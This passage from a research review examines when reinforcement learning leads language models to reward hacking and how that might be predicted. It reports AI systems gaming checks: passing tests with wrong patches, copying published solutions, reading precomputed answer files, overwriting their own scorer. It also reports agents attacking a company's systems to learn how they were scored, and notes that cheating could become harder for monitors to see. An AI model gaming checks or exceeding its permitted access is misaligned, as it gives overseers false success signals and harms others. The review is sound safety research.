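| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

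GPT-5 Nano would appear to be the best of these models under the original checker, although it found a valid rule for only 3% of the puzzles. Models used names more often on harder puzzles. Only models trained against verifiers used names. However, the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models trained against verifiers never used names.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. With the original checker, the rewards from the two checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the original reward kept rising while the reward on renamed puzzles leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the checker that used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

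Both checkers are programs that give immediate, repeatable verdicts, and renaming the trains should add almost nothing to the checking cost. Rater agreement, checking cost and outcome delay would therefore be nearly the same for both runs, although only one led to hacking. The hacking led the gold reward to level off but not to fall.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

In many programming benchmarks, a model reads a bug report for a real program and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Tests then check whether the patch works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often wrong patches pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this kind.

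For each of 49 tasks, Rajan gave a language model the fault report, the tests and the beginning of the correct patch, and had it try to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the fault. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the correct one on the same additional inputs, and counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the correct one.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of tasks were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tasks and tests were the same, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0% when it couldn't see the correct patch, a condition closer to that of a policy in training.

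An earlier version of the audit reported a rate of 28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi cite as 28.5%. That figure included three tasks for which the only passing "exploits" were the correct fix. The newer rates may still be too high, because a patch that behaves differently can be a legitimate alternative. Counting only differences on inputs described in the fault report gives rates of 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

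An attack shows which patches the tests would accept, but a policy might never produce them. Rajan therefore also examined data that developers had used to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept a recorded attempt only if its patch passed the tests, so the tests served as the reward. Rajan compared 873 patches with the correct ones, and 19.4% behaved differently on an input described in the report. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, including some that treated the tests' inputs as special cases. This reviewer and a second AI reviewer both judged 6.4% to be wrong, and at least one of them judged 10.5% to be wrong. No person checked these judgments.

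Rajan also attacked four benchmarks released in 2026, using Sonnet 5.5 both with and without access to the tests:

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 8.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 3.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1.5% |

All four benchmarks have automatic checks, but the highest rate is about 15 times the lowest. A low rate doesn't show that a checker is sound. When Rajan corrupted the correct outputs for 40 of the science tasks, five checkers accepted some of the corrupted versions, and the attacks had exposed none of these faults.

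Good tests can take a long time to write, even if they run quickly. Before Rajan's attack, engineers had spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, and 23% of the sampled tasks were still hackable. Automatic repair is also unreliable. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct patch.

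Existing tests also reject some correct solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training, by having language models write alternative patches and running the tests on them. It concluded that the tests in 1,091 of the tasks would reject a correct patch. A developer who makes tests stricter to prevent hacking may therefore reject good work.

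### Correct outputs obtained by cheating

A policy can also cheat while submitting a correct output. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a frontier model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes remained when access to the website with the solutions was blocked. The tests correctly passed the copied patches, which fixed the faults, but the model had not done the intended task. A check that examines only the output can't detect this kind of cheating, however accurate it is.

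In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) examined models' actions as well as their results. Thirteen models processed data, analyzed computer logs, sped up programs and reconstructed damaged files. A program outside the models' workspace recalculated the correct results, and Thaman used fixed rules to search the record of each run for exploits. In one run, a model found a file of precomputed answers and copied them instead of analyzing the log. Its answer was correct, but the run counted as an exploit.

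Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% on the standard tasks and from 1.2% to 22.3% on harder versions. Every model had a higher rate on the harder versions, which offered the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to complete honestly. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard tasks. Exploit rates also rose sharply when a chain of tasks included a fifth step, the first whose result the model couldn't check for itself.

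The exact figures should be treated with caution. Thaman describes ten instances of each kind of task, with six steps each. One exploit in those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7%, but some reported rates for one kind of task are as low as 0.3%.

Newer benchmarks show large differences between models on the same tasks, which no measure of the task can explain. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 39% and Grok 78%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a different set of 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, in which rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

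Telling a model to work honestly may not reduce reward hacking much. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and classified 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid.

### Cheating in METR's evaluations

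Cheating can make a model's measured ability almost meaningless. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need for it. In some runs, the model had exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those runs:

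| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*, METR found reward hacking in about 1–2% of its test cases for o3 in 2025. METR did not publish a comparable percentage for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the size of the increase is unknown.

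In another evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They had been assigned to break into test programs and retrieve a secret string as proof, but many of them were mistakenly given impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. They could already work out the expected strings, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

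### Coverage and tamper-resistance

The three measures describe how repeatable a verdict is, how much work it takes and how soon it arrives. They leave out coverage, or how much of the intended task the check tests, and tamper-resistance, or how well the check works when the policy tries to read or change what the check depends on. The train puzzles show the effect of coverage, because testing the answer on renamed trains removed the incentive to list names.

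In Thaman's benchmark, making the environment harder to tamper with reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes restricted access to files, protected the scoring process and verified intermediate steps. The models' success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the tasks had not become noticeably harder to solve honestly.

A check that is easy to tamper with can also ruin training, though it doesn't always. Gupta and Joshi describe two experiments in which the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. In one, only two of the eight runs that used reinforcement learning alone learned to do this. In the other, a small model eventually overwrote the program in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

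Perfect agreement between two runs of the same tests is no evidence of either property, because both runs repeat the same mistakes.

Rater agreement could be defended as a predictor by measuring it among people who judge whether a patch solves the problem, which would make programming look less checkable. In Rajan's audit of training data, the tests had accepted all 169 patches that behaved differently on an input described in the report. Two AI reviewers agreed on only 79% of verdicts about whether these patches were wrong (kappa 0.58). These were selected difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary patches is probably higher.

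This version of the measure might explain some of the wrong patches, but it doesn't explain the train puzzles. Raters would almost certainly agree that a list of train names isn't a general rule, so agreement about the intended task would be high, yet the original checker would still reward the list.

### Is hacking just easier to detect here?

Researchers can check for reward hacking by running a program on new inputs or renaming the trains in a puzzle, but they have no equally decisive test for whether a policy has learned to exploit a judge of short stories. Published reports may therefore exaggerate how much more hacking occurs in programming than in writing. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, point out that most known cases were discovered only after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical.

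Better detection is a good reason not to rank kinds of task by their number of reported cases. But those cases still count against the prediction that tasks with exact checks are safe, because better detection doesn't cause the hacking it finds. The researchers used the same detection method in both training runs on train puzzles, and the gap appeared in only one.

Reward hacking can also go undetected in tasks with exact checks. Among Thaman's models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, so a monitor that looked for such statements would miss the other 28%. METR finds it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehavior. If later models cheated much less visibly, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

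### Do these tasks just get more optimization?

Automatic checks let developers train for many steps, so hacking on these tasks may depend more on the amount of training than on the kind of task. Two comparisons fit this explanation. OLMo-3 32B never listed names in 1,000 train puzzles, while OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, did so in 13. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of 13.9%. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which had the same original training but learned more from demonstrations. The DeepSeek models also differ in other parts of their later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

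The hypothesis compares tasks at equal optimization, so exploit counts from frontier models can't refute it. But the amount of optimization doesn't fully explain reward hacking. The two copies of the OLMo model trained for the same number of steps, and Thaman's harder tasks raised exploit rates without more training. More training also doesn't always increase reward hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that the share of rewarded wrong answers did not grow over 400 steps in small models trained on short programs.

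Comparing tasks at equal optimization also leaves out the extra training that fast, cheap checks make possible. With that extra training, easily checked tasks could produce more reward hacking in practice, even if they produced less at equal optimization.

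## Predictors that have been compared with training outcomes

To test a predictor of reward hacking, researchers have to measure it before the hacking occurs and compare it with the results of training. A literature search found no study that does this across tasks for rater agreement, checkability, checking cost or outcome delay.

The closest results do not show whether these measures predict reward hacking across different tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, rates the gap between check and goal for several kinds of task and suggests using the ratings to predict hacking risk. Mathematics is rated low, code low to medium, and web forms high, but the table does not compare these ratings with measured hacking rates. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness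 for 18.6% of prompts, but leaves open whether this would improve reward models. Mahmoud and colleagues measured agreement before training and exploitation afterwards, but they compared judges on the same tasks.

Researchers have tested other predictors, and some have worked well. Most of them predict how often training will reward bad outputs, which is easier than predicting how much worse the policy will become.

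### An audit of leaky tests

Rajan's audit of programming tasks showed that wrong patches can pass the tests, but it compared its findings with public leaderboard scores rather than training outcomes. Models scored 28.6 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks than on others of similar difficulty. But tasks that the audit had flagged without confirming passed a similar statistical check about as well as randomly chosen tasks, so Rajan warns that a correlation with scores cannot validate an audit.

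Zhang ran the missing training experiment, using short Python exercises from a public benchmark, MBPP, which averages 3.1 tests per task. An extended version, MBPP+, averages 105.4. Zhang trained two copies of a model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with identical settings. One copy earned reward for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the extra tests instead. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data for them.

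Before training, each model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang ran them on both the original and the extra tests. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests, out of those that pass the original ones.

Leakiness predicted where training would reward programs that fail the extra tests. Across tasks, its rank correlation with the share of rewarded programs that failed these tests was 0.80 for the first model, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two. Controlling for task difficulty barely changed the first model's correlation. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the first model's rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

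The correlation is high because the audit and the outcome measure nearly the same quantity at different times, and training hardly changed the pattern of errors. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow over 400 steps, or in 800-step runs of the second and third models, though a moderate rise in one of those two models could have gone undetected.

Sixteen programs per task are also too few to find rare errors, and training later exposed leaks in 74 tasks that the audit had rated clean.

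### Exposure and damage

The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other copy. But on 292 tasks kept out of training, its pass rate on the extra tests was 0.20 points lower. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both copies had improved, so failed training does not explain the small gap.

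Exposure is how often training rewards bad outputs. Damage is how much worse the trained policy is than it was before training, or than it would have been with a sound reward. Zhang's audit predicted exposure, but exposure led to little measurable damage in this experiment.

Suppose 50% of a policy's programs are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 40% fail. If training eliminates the failing programs without changing the ratio between the other two kinds, 83% of programs will be correct and 17% will be wrong but pass the tests. The training reward will then overstate success by 17 points, but the gold reward will still have risen.

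This can happen because a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. When both appear in the same group of answers, the reward does not favor the wrong program. In 12–14% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so training favored only wrong programs in those groups. Even then, the policy had no general trick to learn. In the task that supplied the most wrong programs, all 55 were different, and the models had already made similar errors before training.

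Faults in the extra tests also accounted for part of the exposure. Zhang examined all 2,821 of the first model's rewarded programs that failed these tests and found that only 47.6% were genuinely wrong. The others failed for reasons such as defective tests or time limits. For the other two models, 45.4% and 62.8% were wrong.

Leakiness did not reliably predict damage to individual tasks. On the leaky held-out tasks, the first model did 1.60 points better when it had trained on the extra tests, but five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference. The second model did 1.39 points worse when it had trained on the extra tests.

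Exposure can be much more harmful when one trick works on many tasks, as the word "python" did in the arithmetic experiment of Egashira and colleagues. The word had a negative conditional advantage, so rewarding it also rewarded wrong answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that, in a setting where a program can calculate the exact reward, the loss of true reward across four faulty verifiers closely followed what the paper calls selection error. The loss increased 2.3 times as steeply for verifiers that were too generous as for those that were too strict, so two verifiers with the same overall error rate could cause different losses.

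### Which exploit spreads first

An AI judge can have flaws that a policy can exploit on almost any question. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict which flaw a policy will exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward, and tracked 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer that judges sometimes accept.

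For each kind of exploit, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the result by the 256 answers per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. One that appears in 0.3% of answers is rewarded less than once per step, even though the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

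A pattern became established in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to become established was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often in two.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how well several scores separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones in the 24 runs with their four main judges. They used the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

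| Score calculated before training | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, with low accuracy as the warning | 0.379 |

Judges that were more accurate on ordinary answers were exploited more often, not less. In the clearest case, a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while a judge with an accuracy of 0.933 was exploited in only one.

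Exploitation was also more common on harder problems. The researchers compared 12 pairs of training runs, each with one run on a hard set of problems and one on an easy set, using the same judges and seeds. Exploitation occurred in seven of the hard-set runs and none of the easy-set runs. Few answers to a hard problem pass, so an accepted exploit stands out from its group and gets about 2.6 times the learning signal. The two sets also came from different sources, which leaves some doubt about the cause. But the judges and reference answers were equally available for both sets, so checking cost and outcome delay don't obviously explain the difference.

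These forecasts worked partly because the researchers had made the exploits common. Before they fine-tuned the policy on examples of the patterns, only 19 of its 174,760 answers contained one, and runs without those examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In six other runs, they added only two patterns, which together made up 3–3.8% of the examples, and exposure again identified the first exploit every time. Exposure does not predict what happens later, and in some runs a pattern that the judge accepted more readily replaced the first.

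### When hacking becomes dominant

The same exploits can take over at very different times, depending on how developers run the training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with a known loophole. In one version of the problems, the policy could supply its own tests, and in the other it could write programs that handled only the visible examples. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half the outputs were hacks.

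Deng and colleagues compared runs with different models, problem orders, learning rates and numbers of attempts per problem. A policy that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. This doesn't contradict Lyu's result, which came from comparing patterns within the same run. More attempts per problem led to earlier onset, probably because the policy was more likely to find the loophole. Starting with easy problems also tended to lead to earlier onset, perhaps because the hard problems that followed produced few honest successes to compete with the hacks.

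The simulator SimHack tracks the probabilities of three behaviors on each problem: a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It learns from earlier runs how a reward for a behavior on one problem changes behavior on the others. Its developers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the results of eight training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model, without training the larger model.

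The predicted median onset differed from the actual median by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between the two across setups was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies considerably between runs. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

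This is strong evidence that some hacking is predictable, but the simulator needs earlier runs on the same problems in which someone has identified the hacks, so it cannot predict the use of a loophole that nobody has seen. The results are also evidence against any forecast based on the task alone, because reordering the problems, without changing them or their tests, changed when hacking began.

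### Warning signs during training

Other predictors use measurements from the first part of a training run. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tracked answers to 64 prompts as small policies, about the size of GPT-2, were trained. Abahana counted reward hacking whenever the reward model's score for a prompt rose between two checkpoints while an AI judge's score fell, then fitted a statistical model to predict these cases from information available at the earlier checkpoint, such as both scores, the answer's length and the KL divergence.

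The model's ROC-AUC was 0.821, but only 16.7% of its warnings were correct. Hacking made up 6.6% of the test cases. The published rates imply that the model caught about 30 of 38 hacks and raised about 150 false alarms. Such warnings could help a developer decide which answers to check by hand, as Abahana suggests.

Even the 0.821 may overstate how well the model predicts. Abahana split the cases at random, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the fitting and test data. The strongest predictor was a high earlier score from the judge. An answer that happens to score well has more room to fall, so part of the prediction may be regression toward the average.

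The warning signs also included disagreement between two AI judges, which had a small negative weight. The model therefore predicted slightly less hacking where the judges disagreed more, contrary to the agreement hypothesis. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the weight depends on the other measurements in the model, and disagreement about one answer differs from low rater agreement on a task.

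Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with faulty tests. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a solution and asked it whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution might pass. The model got better at answering these questions before it began hacking often. They report that when a checkpoint scored high on the questions but showed little visible hacking, frequent hacking followed later in training. Actual performance also declined in this run, with the share of solutions passing the full tests falling from a peak of 49% near step 100 to 12%.

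The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of exploits while they were still too rare to observe. The estimates were far too low, but their trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated six kinds of exploit that became common from ten cases that did not (ROC-AUC 1.00). The experiment used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning, and the task was mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that were not. EleutherAI calls the result promising but inconclusive.

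### Reward-model accuracy and variance

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether this accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. They trained language models with different reward models, had people compare the trained models on a public site, and checked which of 12 measures best predicted people's preferences. Accuracy on human comparisons was among the better predictors. However, the study measured the quality of the finished policies, and a policy can finish well below its own peak and still be better than the others.

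Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied overoptimization directly in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They note that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of trained policies. Benchmarks predicted overoptimization better when the good and bad responses differed in little besides correctness, when each reward model made many comparisons, and when the responses came from many different models. But the benchmarks that tracked overoptimization most closely were worse at predicting some kinds of final performance, so a developer may need separate tests for the two.

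Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly while giving nearly all of the policy's responses almost the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is then very slow, however accurate the reward model is. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can produce a better policy in the same time. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works for one language model may fail with another.

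Low variance in a reward model's scores mainly predicts slower learning. It is a weak predictor of hacking, because widely spread scores let a policy learn faster from both the reward model's mistakes and its correct judgments.

### Comparing the predictors

The figures below are on different scales and come from different experiments, so they don't rank the predictors against one another.

| What researchers measured | When | Outcome | Strength of the link |
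|---|---|---|---|
| Leakiness of a task's tests (Zhang) | Before training | Exposure: share of rewarded programs that fail extra tests | Rank correlation 0.70–0.81 |
| Leakiness of a task's tests (Zhang) | Before training | Damage on held-out tasks | Inconsistent between models |
| Exposure of each exploit (Lyu and colleagues) | Before training | Which exploit spreads first | Correct in 12 of 12 main runs |
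| Simulation based on smaller runs (Deng and colleagues) | Before training the larger model | When half of outputs are hacks | Rank correlation 0.85 over eight setups |
| Scores, length and other features of an answer (Abahana) | At the previous checkpoint | Reward rises while judged quality falls | ROC-AUC 0.821, precision 16.7% |
| Trend in estimated exploit probability (EleutherAI) | First few checkpoints | Whether an exploit becomes common | ROC-AUC 1.00 on 16 easy cases |
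| Reward-model accuracy (Frick and colleagues) | Before training | People's preference for the trained policy | Positive, but depends on the comparisons |
| Variance of reward scores (Razin and colleagues) | Before training | Speed of learning | Low variance slows training at any accuracy |

Only the leakiness audit ranks tasks, but it requires the extra tests. A developer who can run those tests throughout training could use them as the reward, so the audit is most useful when the developer can run a better check on a few thousand outputs but not on every output in training.

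### Capability thresholds

A forecast made with one model can fail for a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated environments with flawed proxy rewards. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, the precision of the available actions and the quality of the observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

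In some cases, true reward dropped abruptly once capability passed a threshold. In a version of the traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues later used, smaller networks learned to merge cars onto the highway, while larger ones learned to block the ramp. The task and reward were the same for both. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have suggested that larger ones would merge cars better.

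SimHack successfully forecast a larger model's hacking from a smaller model's runs, but that does not remove this problem. Both models could already find the loophole, so the simulator only had to predict how fast a known behavior would spread. If a small model never finds the exploit, its runs contain no hacking to learn from, and a forecast based on them would wrongly suggest that the larger model is safe.

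## How the three measures could be tested directly

A direct test would take two experiments. The first would compare many tasks to see whether rater agreement, the cost ratio or the resolution delay predicts where the gold reward falls. The second would change each measure on a single task to see whether it causes the fall. Nobody has run either experiment, but the designs proposed here borrow several methods from published studies.

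### Comparing many tasks

Researchers would train one model on many tasks, with the same algorithm and settings each time, and publish their predicted ranking of the tasks in advance. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Sample outputs from the untrained model and have at least two raters judge 200 of them independently. Record how often the raters agree, what each check costs and how long the true outcome takes to appear.
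2. Build a proxy reward for each task.
3. Optimize against it, using best-of-n selection with the same n for every task and, separately, reinforcement learning up to the same KL divergence.
4. Every 20 training steps, score the policy's answers to new prompts with a gold reward that plays no part in training.

The raters should judge answers to the prompts that training will use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that a reward model's accuracy can be misleading if researchers measure it on other prompts or on other models' outputs. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that accuracy predicted reinforcement learning results less well when the prompts changed, but that measuring it on the policy's own outputs did not consistently improve the prediction. Including high-quality responses in the comparisons did help in reinforcement learning,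 so raters should also judge some outputs from best-of-n selection.

High costs and long delays can do harm by pushing developers toward cheaper or earlier substitutes. If researchers build every proxy in the same way, they remove that effect from the experiment. A fairer test would give every task the same budget and deadline, and let developers who don't know the hypothesis build the best proxy they can. With $5,000, they could buy 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, but only 58 expert reviews at the $86 that Patwardhan and colleagues estimated for professional work. Running the experiment with both standardized and developer-built proxies would show how much of any relationship between the three measures and reward hacking comes from the developers' choices.

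Best-of-n selection takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but its results may not carry over. In experiments by Wen, Lou and colleagues, reward-model accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the outcome of best-of-n selection on prompts of that kind, but only 0.15 with the outcome of reinforcement learning.

### Why a few task categories are not enough

A small experiment can easily miss a real relationship. The usual calculation converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). As *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains, the estimate of z is approximately normal, with a variance of 1/(N − 3) for N independent cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation with a two-sided 5% test, researchers need about

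N = 3 + (2.80/z)².

| Number of tasks | Smallest correlation the test would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 29 | 0.50 |
| 85 | 0.30 |

The comparison of medicine, science, dialogue and writing could therefore have detected only a nearly perfect relationship. Ten tasks would be enough to detect a correlation as strong as the 0.80 between Zhang's leakiness audit and later exposure. But that audit measured almost the same quantity as the outcome, and an index that describes only the task is unlikely to correlate with the outcome as strongly.

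These numbers are minimums because a rank correlation needs a few more tasks and the formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 85 tasks were 17 groups of five variants, with one index value per group and a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes within a group, they would provide about as much information as 28 independent tasks.

Chance differences between training runs also make correlations harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, but half of the variation in measured outcomes between tasks comes from the random seed. With one run per task, the expected correlation drops to 0.35, and detecting it takes 61 tasks. Four runs per task reduce the number of tasks needed to 37, but raise the total number of runs from 61 to 148. If training is the main expense, it is better to add tasks than runs per task, although some repeat runs are necessary to estimate the noise.

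### Measuring the damage

The main outcomes would be the peak gold reward, the loss from that peak and the step at which the proxy and gold rewards start to diverge. Kim and colleagues summarize the whole course of optimization in one number, the degree of overoptimization. They plot both rewards against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and divide the area between the curves by the area under the gold curve. This number alone can't show whether the gold reward fell. For example, it equals 2 when the gold reward is d and the proxy reward is 3d, in which case the gold reward never falls. It also equals 2 over the range from d = 0 to d = 4 when the proxy reward is d and the gold reward is d(1 − d/4), which rises and then returns to zero.

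Wen, Lou and colleagues train one copy of the model on the proxy reward and a second copy, with identical settings, directly on the gold reward. They then divide the first copy's gain in gold reward by the second copy's gain. If the model starts at 20%, the first copy reaches 50% and the second reaches 80%, the ratio is 0.5. A negative ratio means that training on the proxy left the policy worse than it started. The ratio makes tasks with different scales comparable, but it becomes unstable when the second copy hardly improves, so researchers should also report the loss in points.

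The second copy also helps to distinguish hacking from a failure to learn:

| Copy trained on the gold reward | Copy trained on the proxy reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward stays flat | Both rewards stay flat | The task is too hard for this model, or already too easy |
| Gold reward rises | Both rewards stay flat | The proxy provides too little signal |
| Gold reward rises | Proxy reward rises, gold reward stalls or falls | The policy exploits the proxy |

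Gupta and Joshi recommend two more baselines, one with random rewards and one that rewards only the answer's format, to show how much a model improves without any information about correctness. They also recommend reporting the best and final checkpoints, which are already needed to calculate the loss from the peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) calculates the correlation between the rewards over a moving window of training to find when they diverge. In its experiment on legal reasoning, the correlation was already near zero early in training, so it did not clearly show when the divergence began. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. An evaluation that began at step 50 would have missed the start of this decline.

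A simpler rule would date the separation to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which the gold reward is clearly below its earlier peak and the proxy reward is higher than it was at that peak. Averages can still miss differences among the highest-scoring outputs. Wolf and colleagues, who say these differences affect optimization more, put the two rewards on a common scale and compare their whole distributions.

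### Can a biased judge create the gap?

On tasks without exact answers, the gold reward often comes from another AI judge, which may be biased. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between their training judge's scores and those of a stronger gold judge widened from 29 to 44 points in the largest model's medical run. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain the widening, because it would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount. If the gold judge scored every response ten points too low, its score would still fall by the same amount from its peak to the end of the run.

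The argument is correct for a constant bias and for one kind that varies. Suppose the training judge accepts 90% of the criteria that a response meets and 30% of those it doesn't. If the share of criteria met rises from 20% to 60%, the judge's score rises from 42% to 66%. The judge's score still moves in the same direction as the true score, but the gap between them shrinks from 22 points to 6 although the judge hasn't changed. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of hacking, and Yang and colleagues likewise say they never interpret it.

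The argument fails if the gold judge assesses some kinds of criteria more accurately than others. Suppose half of the criteria concern clinical reasoning and half concern format. The gold judge marks as met 60% of the reasoning criteria that responses meet and 40% of those they don't. For format criteria, the figures are 90% and 10%.

| Criteria | Truly met, before → after training | Gold judge's score, before → after training |
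|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 40% → 60% | 48% → 52% |
| Format | 60% → 50% | 58% → 50% |
| All | 50% → 55% | 53% → 51% |

The responses improved, and an accurate training judge would score them higher, but the gold judge's score fell even though its error rates stayed the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy, but in this example a change in the mix of criteria that the policy meets is enough to lower the score.

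Breaking the scores down by criterion would reveal this pattern. Yang and colleagues did this for the responses at step 600. In the largest model's medical run, the training judge accepted but the gold judge rejected 41.5% of all criteria, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. The judges therefore disagreed mostly in one direction, but the figures don't show which judge was right.

A gold judge can also miss hacking. For example, when Liu and colleagues' policy learned to refuse requests, both rewards rose. Human experts should therefore compare responses from the start, the peak and the end of training without knowing which is which. At $86 per review, scoring 100 responses from each of these three points would cost about $26,000 per task. Scoring 100 responses at each of 30 evaluations would be too expensive, at $258,000 per task.

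### One task with a hidden exact check

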